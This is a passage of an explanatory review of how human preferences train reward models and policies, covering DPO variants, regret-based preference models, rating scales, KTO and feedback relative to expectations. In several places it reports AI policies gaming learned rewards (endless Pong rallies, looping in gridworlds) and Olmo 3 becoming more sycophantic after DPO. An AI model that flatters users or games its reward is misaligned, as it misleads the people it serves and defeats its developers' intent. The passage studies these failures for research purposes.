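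*Ministral 3* (2026), a report from Mistral, describes an online form of DPO. The current policy generates two answers to each prompt, and a pairwise reward model picks the better one. This aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset, and it helped with faults such as answers that never end.

Nvidia still uses human comparisons, but it uses them to train a judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores answers. The training data included HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and votes by users of a public chatbot arena. The report cites evidence that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are harder for a policy to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares every pair of answers that the policy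 samples for a prompt. It writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, scores each one and then ranks them.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which presents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference pairs with a deliberate gap in quality. The idea, called delta learning, is that the contrast between two answers matters more than how good either one is, so a pair can improve a model even when imitating the better answer would not. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs used no judge. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote each preferred answer, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote each rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

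These unjudged pairs go through the same loss as human comparisons, but their labels only record which model wrote each answer. DPO can therefore reinforce any consistent difference between the two models, whether or not it makes the answers better. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it. Training on the unjudged pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs alone.

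### One label per pair

The Bradley-Terry model has plenty of data in a chatbot arena, where users vote between the answers of two models. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N.

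Reward modelling can still work because the network computes scores from features of the text, so a label on one answer is also evidence about similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, such a network recovers the true differences in reward. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the features and that the difference between a labeler's biases towards two answers follows the logistic distribution. It also requires that few comparisons be lopsided, because when one answer wins almost every time, a tiny error in the estimated probability means a large error in the estimated difference in reward.

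Pooling labels from different people makes preference probabilities harder to interpret. If the randomness comes from which labeler answers, a probability of 0.73 can mean that 73% of people always prefer response A to response B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled and which loss they used.

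Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is unnecessary, because a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. Their alternative ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to tell winning answers from losing ones, using the classifier's raw score as the reward. They compared the two methods by having each reward model pick the best of 500 answers, across six language models and more than 12,000 runs. The classifier did better overall and was more robust to label noise, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

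Human labels are probably noisier than that. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If their judgments were independent, between 16% and 27% of the labels went against the majority view, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread across comparisons. That favours the classifier, but the evidence is limited because an existing reward model supplied all the labels, with artificial noise, and the trained reward models were small and worked from fixed features.

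Getting the order right is enough for picking the best of 500 answers, but not for training a policy with a drift penalty, because that policy also depends on how far apart the rewards are. If a reward model scored A, B and C at 4, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the order would be the same, but with λ = 1 the policy would give A 94% of the time instead of 67%.

In the experiments, comparing answers to different prompts also helped. Two random answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so their label is close to random. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, labelers get 67.5% of such pairs right, and 84.3% if the variance in quality is ten times as large. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, and training on those pairs produced better reward models. The gain was largest when the answers to each prompt were very similar. A reward model can easily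 score answers to two unrelated questions, but people may find them much harder to compare, and the experiments didn't test this.

### Labels from an older policy

A reward model learns from the answers a policy produced when the labels were collected. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

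More labels from the start of training might not have helped. Suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The starting policy writes short answers, and labelers usually prefer the longer of two, so the reward model learns to add reward for each word. The policy then learns to write answers well past the length at which people would start to prefer the shorter one. Further comparisons between short answers would only reinforce the reward for each added word.

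Ackermann and colleagues argue this more generally. A reward model that can't represent people's utility exactly will learn the approximation that fits best on the answers in its training data. Once the policy produces different answers, a different approximation would fit better, so standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers.

New labels on new answers would fix this but cost money. The proposed correction reuses the old labels and gives each comparison a weight, equal to how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair:

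weight = [π_now(winner) × π_now(loser)] / [π_old(winner) × π_old(loser)]

If the old policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each, and the new one produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, a comparison of A with B gets a weight of 1.47, A with C gets 0.54, and B with C gets 0.20. In the example about length, the few long answers in the old data would count for much more. The researchers train the policy until it stops improving, retrain the reward model with the new weights, and repeat. They also move the reference point of the drift penalty to the latest policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate there.

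In a toy problem with a very small reward network, three rounds of the method came close to the best possible policy, while the standard method stalled. On a summarisation task, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 65% to 80% for one with 6.9 billion. A large reward model was used both to provide the labels and to judge the summaries. When GPT-4.1 nano was used for both instead, the win rate rose from 57% to 70%. On a chatbot task, the gains after three rounds were only about 3 percentage points.

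It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate single-run test, the standard method won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point of the penalty, with no reweighting, raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The weights were also very mild. The raw ratios vary enormously for long answers, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair a million times more likely under the new policy therefore counts only 1.4% more than before.

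## What people judge when they compare behaviour: return or regret

When Christiano and colleagues scored a video clip by adding up its predicted rewards, they assumed that people compare clips by what happens within them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Their example is two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The car loses some reward for the scrape and loses none in the first clip, so someone who compared rewards would pick the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would pick the second.

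### Two ways to score a segment

The usual model applies the Bradley-Terry rule to each segment's own return, known as its partial return because it ignores whatever happens afterwards. Regret requires two more quantities. V\*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally after that. The difference between them is the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment adds up these shortfalls:

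regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A\*(sₜ, aₜ)

P(segment 1 over segment 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

If every action has a certain result, Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for that step plus the value of the next state. The values of the states in between then cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(start) − [return of the segment + V\*(end)]

For example, a robot might receive a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away from the goal.

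| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the starting state | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the final state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Under the partial-return model, a person is equally likely to pick either segment, whereas under the regret model they have a 98% chance of picking the one that moves toward the goal.

The comparison is more complicated when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 50, so buyers lose 0.5 on average. Buying it has a regret of 0.5 whether or not it wins. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) defines another model based on the change in expected return, which is the segment's return plus V\*(end) minus V\*(start). This equals negative regret when outcomes are certain, but it gives a winning ticket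 a score of 49. People who judge by regret would usually rather not buy a ticket, while people who judge by the change in expected return would rather have bought the winning one.

The return and regret models predict the same preferences if each action has a certain outcome and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, as long as nothing follows the answer.

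### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences identify the optimal policies. Suppose an oracle compares every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, and a learner fits the regret model to the results. Any reward function and discount factor that achieve the lowest loss will have the same optimal policies as the true ones. This is because only segments containing nothing but optimal actions have zero regret, so they rank highest in the oracle's ordering. These segments show which actions are optimal in each state, and any learned reward that reproduces the ordering must have the same optimal actions. The result holds even if the oracle makes mistakes, provided that it picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time.

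Partial return offers no such guarantee in three situations:

- **The oracle never makes mistakes.** Suppose one action safely earns 0 and another has even chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The oracle ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A noisy oracle would reveal the size of the prize by how often it picked each outcome.
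- **The task can end at different times.** Adding the same number to the reward for every step raises the returns of two equally long segments by the same amount. In the robot example, a reward of +1 per step would fit the preferences as well as −1, and the best policy would then be to avoid the goal forever.
- **Each segment has only one step.** The discount factor has no effect on the return of a single step, so the preferences contain no information about it, even though the best policy may depend on it.

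The theorem describes what a learner could infer if people judged by regret. Knox and colleagues ran a study to find out whether people do.

### The delivery study

The researchers recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short jobs, and taught them a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the game. Each move costs 1, or 2 on brick, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The instructions presented these rewards as amounts of money, so the researchers knew what utility participants were supposed to apply. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long.

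The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The table shows how well each model predicted held-out preferences. The last column converts the average loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
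|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The model in the last row fits separate weights to the value of the starting state, the return and the value of the final state. The regret model fixes these weights at −1, 1 and 1, and the partial-return model fixes them at 0, 1 and 0. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. So the participants gave the final state almost as much weight as the regret model does, but the starting state only about half as much.

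Regret predicted people's choices slightly better than return did. The researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the table doesn't show how often the difference would matter in ordinary data.

They split the preferences into equal parts, learned a reward from each part, and scored the best policy for that reward on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. With about 18 to 90 preferences per part, the regret model produced a policy that scored above 0.9 more often than the return model did. With 181 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher.

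The partial-return model needed extra data to do this well. It performed badly on the first 1,437 preferences, so the researchers collected more pairs specifically to improve it, including pairs in which one segment ended early. These show whether an extra move gains or loses reward, because the learner treats rewards after the game ends as 0. Without the early endings, the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random behaviour, while the regret model scored 0.999.

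Knox and colleagues also tested each model on 100 random maps, using synthetic preferences generated by that model. With 30 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000, the numbers were 96 and 91.

### The cost of computing regret

A learner can add up the rewards in a segment immediately, but to compute regret it needs the optimal values under its current guess about the reward. In principle, it has to solve the task again after every update. Knox and colleagues approximated this by generating 70 policies in advance and calculating what each would encounter on average, such as the number of coins and roadblocks. Multiplying these averages by a candidate set of reward weights gives the value of each policy, and the best of the 70 is treated as the optimal one. This worked for a reward with six features, though training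 was slower and less stable than with partial return. A harder task would need a good set of policies, and it isn't obvious how to choose them.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to avoid computing optimal values. They assume that the ideal policy maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, with weight α. For such a policy, π\*(a | s) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α), so the advantage equals α × log π\*(a | s). Substituting this into the regret model gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

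loss = −log σ(α × Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the winner − α × Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the loser)

Training on this loss requires neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. With unlimited regret-based preferences, it provably recovers the optimal policy. It also removes the arbitrary constant that causes trouble for partial return, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images as input, the method matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, while running 1.6 times as fast and using parameters four times as efficiently. With denser preference data, it outperformed them on five of six tasks. But when data are limited, many policies can fit them equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes one remedy, which penalises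 drift from a reference policy by replacing log π with log(π/π_ref). For segments of a single step, this gives the DPO loss from the previous section.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most systems still fit the partial-return model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what these systems learn if people actually judge by regret. In both models, the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two sums, which are sums of rewards in the partial-return model and of advantages in the regret model. If people judge by regret, the function fitted to their preferences is therefore an estimate of the optimal advantage function, A\*, which the reinforcement learning stage then uses as a reward.

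Using the estimated advantages as rewards is harmless if the estimate is exact. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages, so the highest possible return is 0. A policy achieves it by always taking the best action, whatever the discount factor. Using advantages as rewards can also speed up learning, because the reward for each step already reflects its later consequences. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the estimated advantages than on the true reward. But the reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because picking the action with the highest advantage in each state would give the same policy.

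Errors in the estimate can break this equivalence. In the robot example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the learned values are all 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and −0.5. A policy trained with these values as rewards can walk back and forth forever, earning 1 per round trip, and never reach the goal. Picking the action with the highest value in each state would still lead straight to the goal. If errors instead make the total for every loop negative, the policy will end a task that it should have continued.

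Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs on small gridworlds with synthetic preferences. The approaches performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which one did better. Adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 from then on, brought the highest value in each state closer to 0 but didn't fully solve the problem.

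*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a related mistake can be disastrous. In its example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal, and then wait a long time for another chance. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent can reach it about once every 100 steps, for an average reward of about 0.19 per step. People value the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, so a learner may infer that the state itself is rewarding. If the learned reward for it is 1, the policy that maximizes the learned reward stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

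The results differ because the learned reward in this example depends only on the state, so the policy can collect the value of the intermediate state at every step by staying there. An advantage also depends on the action and subtracts the value of the current state, so staying there would score below 0. The reassuring result therefore applies only if the reward model can represent advantages.

### Conversations with several turns

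Standard fine-tuning treats each answer as a single step, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 when the conversation continues. That choice is hard to justify if labelers judge by partial return. If they judge by regret, the learned score is an advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns, so choosing the answer with the highest score is correct. For example, a labeler who judged by regret would give credit to a clarifying question that is useless by itself but leads to a much better answer on the next turn.

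The training code is the same under either interpretation. Knox and colleagues suggest that regret gives a more consistent account of why fine-tuning works, but their experiments were all in gridworlds, so they provide no direct evidence about how labelers judge text.

Whether people judge return or regret would matter more if developers added up the scores over several turns. Labelers usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt include a separate arbitrary constant. When scores are summed over turns, these constants could reward the model for prolonging a conversation or for cutting it short.

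### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's preferences closer to the model rather than change the model. They tested three interventions in the delivery game. The first displayed each segment's return or regret next to it, which is possible only if the true reward is already known. The second taught people to calculate return or regret, with practice and feedback, and then asked them to use it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" in the control group to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

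The table shows how many choices matched the target model if one treats it as free of noise.

| Intervention | Target | People (treated / control) | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
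| Training, then a different game | Return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

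Showing people the quantity and training them within the same game had large, statistically significant effects for both models. Training for return also carried over to a new spaceship game, but training for regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation. They still agreed with the rule more, rating their agreement 6.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for return.

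Rewording the question significantly affected accuracy only for return. In the game with chance, tunnels sent the van to random places, and the question meant to make people judge by the change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Measured by loss, this wording significantly shifted people towards regret instead.

In all four comparisons without chance, preferences in the control groups, which received no intervention, matched regret more often than return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the delivery study's finding, although the games were very similar.

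In most cases, the altered answers also led to near-optimal policies more often. The main exception was training for return, where the learned rewards were poor even though people followed the rule. The arbitrary constant was again a problem because only 72 of the 500 pairs included a segment that ended early. Adding 50 synthetic labels for such pairs improved the results.

Most of the groups were very small, and the significance tests were based on the number of preferences rather than the number of people, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first experiment on wording. Because the researchers told participants what the rewards were, the experiments can't show whether these interventions would distort the answers of people who bring their own preferences.

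### Recognising good decisions

The regret model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery game so that bad moves were obvious but the best move was often hard to find, and regret still predicted choices better than return. But the participants had learned the rules and passed a test on them. In a less familiar task, a labeler might reject a good shortcut because they can't see where it leads. A learning algorithm that assumed the labeler could see this would wrongly infer that the shortcut was a bad choice.

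In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy replace the true value of the final state with the value the person believes will follow. They call the result the bootstrapped return and show that a learner can still infer the person's goals under this model, whatever those beliefs are.

Knox and colleagues also simulated what happens when the assumed model is wrong. Fitting the regret model to preferences based on return gave worse policies than fitting the return model to preferences based on regret. They don't consider this worrying, because people didn't seem to judge by return. But developers who are unsure how their labelers judge may get worse policies by wrongly assuming regret than by wrongly assuming return.

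## Ratings, approval and strength of preference

A comparison shows which of two answers a labeler prefers, but not how strongly, or whether either answer is good. A rating or a mark of approval applies to a single answer, so it can show whether that answer meets some standard. Labelers can also state the strength of a preference, or reveal it by how quickly they choose. This extra information helps only if the learner interprets it correctly.

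### Two readings of a score

Suppose labelers grade answers from 1 to 3. The simplest way to learn from the grades is regression, which trains the reward model to predict the number itself:

loss = (r(answer) − grade)²

Regression treats the grade as a measurement, so the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3. The ordered logit model, which Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use for ratings, treats the grade as a category. The rater perceives the answer's utility plus some random error, and cutpoints divide the range of perceived utility into grades:

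P(grade k) = σ(cₖ − r) − σ(cₖ₋₁ − r)

Here cₖ is the cutpoint between grade k and the next grade up. Nothing lies below the lowest grade or above the highest, so the outermost cutpoints are minus and plus infinity. With cutpoints at 0.5 and 1.5, answers A, B and C get these grades:

| Answer | Utility | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 2.44 |
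| B | 1 | 38% | 24% | 38% | 2.00 |
| C | 0 | 62% | 20% | 18% | 1.56 |

B's utility is in the middle of the range for grade 2, but B gets that grade only 24% of the time because the random error is large compared with the width of the range.

With many ratings, regression learns the average grade. It puts A above B, and B above C, by 0.44 instead of 1. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion would do little harm, since a lighter drift penalty could make up for it, but gaps near the top of the scale shrink more. An answer with a utility of 6 would get an average grade of 2.98, only 0.54 above A, although its utility is 4 higher. The ordered logit model can recover the full difference from how rarely the better answer misses the top grade, but this takes many ratings.

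The ordered logit model is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model because it treats a rating as a comparison with a standard in the rater's head. The loss for a top grade is −log σ(r − 1.5), which is the Bradley-Terry loss when the rated answer is preferred to an imaginary answer with a reward of 1.5. The loss for the lowest grade is the Bradley-Terry loss when an imaginary answer with a reward of 0.5 is preferred to the rated one. A middle grade pulls the reward towards 1.

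Baur and colleagues learn the cutpoints along with the reward, so the grades don't have to be evenly spaced. In their tests, 256 simulated ratings were enough to match training on the true reward in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. In a gridworld, ratings were enough to locate the goal reliably but gave little information about the rest of the map.

### Strict raters and tired raters

Some raters are stricter than others. Suppose a stricter rater has cutpoints of 1.5 and 2.5. This rater gives A the same mix of grades that the first rater gives B. If the strict rater grades A and the lenient one grades B, their grades don't distinguish the answers. A comparison avoids this problem because one person judges both answers, so their strictness cancels out. A learner can also fit separate cutpoints for each rater, but this requires enough ratings from each one.

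The same person's ratings can also change during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in sequence. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but one worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. That worker also failed four of ten attention checks. Two others drifted more gradually and passed the checks. These three were chosen because they drifted, so they don't show how common drift is. The decline was visible because the images had correct labels. Chatbot answers usually have no correct rating to compare against, so a rater who becomes harsher looks the same as a model that is getting worse.

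### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings and preferences directly. Annotators rated two answers to the same prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. Most tasks had three to five annotators.

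The preferences correlated strongly with the difference in helpfulness scores (r = 0.90), although the annotators had just rated the answers and may have wanted to be consistent. When the two scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons capture many small differences that a five-point scale misses.

Annotators agreed only moderately about the direction and strength of preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each task and dropped tasks where annotators disagreed widely or the average was close to a tie. Much of that increase comes from the filtering itself, because removing labels that disagree raises agreement.

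They trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each involve picking the better of two answers.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
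| Bradley-Terry scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The scaled version multiplies the loss by the strength m, from 1 to 3:

loss = −m × log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

"Much better" then has the same effect as three identical labels. Unlike a margin, this doesn't demand a minimum gap between the scores.

The difference between regression and the scaled loss is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point on each score. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels. The combination did best, which suggests that ratings and preferences contain partly different information. But strength labels made almost no difference when they trained a policy with DPO. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, with error margins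 of about 3 points.

Regression has a practical advantage because its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful. For instance, a developer can discard all training examples that score below 3. The scores from the best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

### Approval without pairs

Approval is a rating with two grades and one cutpoint. Feedback such as thumbs-up clicks has this form, and developers can collect it without showing anyone two answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a policy directly on such labels, much as DPO trains one on pairs. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also uses the log-ratio of new to old probabilities as the implied reward:

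loss for a good answer = w_good × [1 − σ(λ × (log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] − z))]

loss for a bad answer = w_bad × [1 − σ(λ × (z − log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]))]

The weights w_good and w_bad set how much each kind of label counts, and λ acts like the drift penalty in DPO. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, which equals the average log-ratio of the current policy's own answers. It works like a cutpoint that moves as the policy changes. If training raises the implied reward of a good answer by moving the policy indiscriminately away from the starting one, z rises too and the loss barely improves.

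The earlier policy gives A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%, with log-ratios of 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, so z is 0.27. With λ and the weights set to 1, the loss is 0.40 for approval of A, 0.64 for approval of B and 0.17 for disapproval of C. Computing z exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z by pairing each prompt with the answer to a different prompt in the batch, averaging the log-ratios of these pairs, and replacing a negative average with 0.

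KTO's loss is 1 minus a probability, while a likelihood-based loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The difference matters when a label strongly contradicts the policy. If an approved answer has a log-ratio 10 below z, the logarithmic loss pushes on it with a strength of almost 1, but KTO pushes with a strength of only 0.00005. Mislabelled examples therefore do less damage under KTO. However, KTO can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn, and may then underfit. In one test, switching to a logarithmic loss lowered the score on a set of school maths problems from 53.5 to 42.5, and removing z lowered it to 49.5.

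KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. To compare the two on the same data, the researchers split each preference pair into a good answer and a bad one. KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model when they discarded 90% of the good answers and raised w_good to compensate. In another test they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO then won 63% of its comparisons with reference answers, while DPO, trained on all the pairs, won 60%. The difference was within the margin of error.

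Most of this evidence comes from relabeled comparisons, not real approvals. If a labeler prefers A to B, the conversion marks B as bad, although B is correct and a person might well have approved it. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the conversion naive. They recommend KTO for data that are already binary, especially if good and bad labels are unbalanced, and expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise or contradiction.

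KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. In their 1992 study of gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO keeps the reference point but weights good and bad labels equally by default, and its recommended settings give good examples up to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. Its success is therefore little evidence that labelers judge text the way people judge gambles.

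### Praise relative to expectations

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expect. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They learned that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. Participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

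| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was an improvement for the bad dog, so it tended to earn praise, and the other dogs tended to get punishment for it. Neither a fixed reward nor regret explains this pattern, because the step is equally far from optimal in all three cases. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage relative to the learner's current policy:

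A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

This has the same form as the optimal advantage in the previous section, but the baseline is what the learner usually achieves instead of the best it could achieve. For the three answers, with a single step and no noise, the feedback would be:

| Current policy | Expected return | Feedback on A | Feedback on B | Feedback on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
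| Each a third of the time | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A 67%, B 24%, C 9% | 1.58 | 0.42 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| Always A | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Answer B earns praise at first and punishment later. Praise for answer A fades to nothing as the learner improves, even though A is the best answer throughout. A learner that pools these numbers as fixed ratings will wrongly interpret the change in expectations as a change in the quality of the answers.

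TAMER, an earlier method, had this problem. It treated each piece of feedback as an example of the reward for a recent action, and picked the action with the highest estimated reward. In one demonstration, the trainer taught a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. But when the trainer gave it one more reward for staying, it moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts and lowered the estimate for staying.

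MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH, skips the reward estimate and uses the feedback to change the policy directly:

change in parameters = step size × feedback × ∇ log π(a | s)

Any positive feedback, however small, makes an action more likely. COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only three. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used techniques that suited COACH, so this was more a demonstration than a fair comparison. Later, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can end up with suboptimal behaviour, even when the feedback is an advantage. It proposed a variant that provably converges whether trainers give feedback as a reward, an advantage or a judgement of the policy.

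KTO's moving reference point resembles this account, but the resemblance is partly superficial because the reference point moves during training, while the labels come from people who saw answers collected beforehand and whose expectations never changed. Fading praise matters more when people keep rating a model as it improves. Clear definitions for each grade might reduce the effect, though the dog experiment didn't test that.

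### Trade-offs between prompts

One network handles every prompt under a drift penalty, so improving its answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons can't determine how to make such trade-offs. Information about which answers are better would be enough if the policy could give the best possible answer to every prompt.

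In one example, a model corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, for a gain of 100. A second model leaves the error but improves the spelling and style of two other answers, for a gain of 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although its total gain is only 0.4.

They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons between answers to the same prompt can select the most preferred model for every possible set of developer preferences and feasible models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are then identical, so the algorithm picks the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

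Whitfill and Slocum also looked for trade-offs in a real DPO run. The average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases could come from noise or overfitting, so the figure doesn't measure how often improvement on one prompt made another worse.

The theorem concerns labels without noise. With noisy labels, the Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a gap from how often people choose the better answer. But this frequency measures how reliably people notice a difference and agree on it, which can be unrelated to how much the difference matters. Almost everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake or one with obviously dangerous medical advice, so the model would assign about the same value to fixing either. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so the frequency can't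 be observed.

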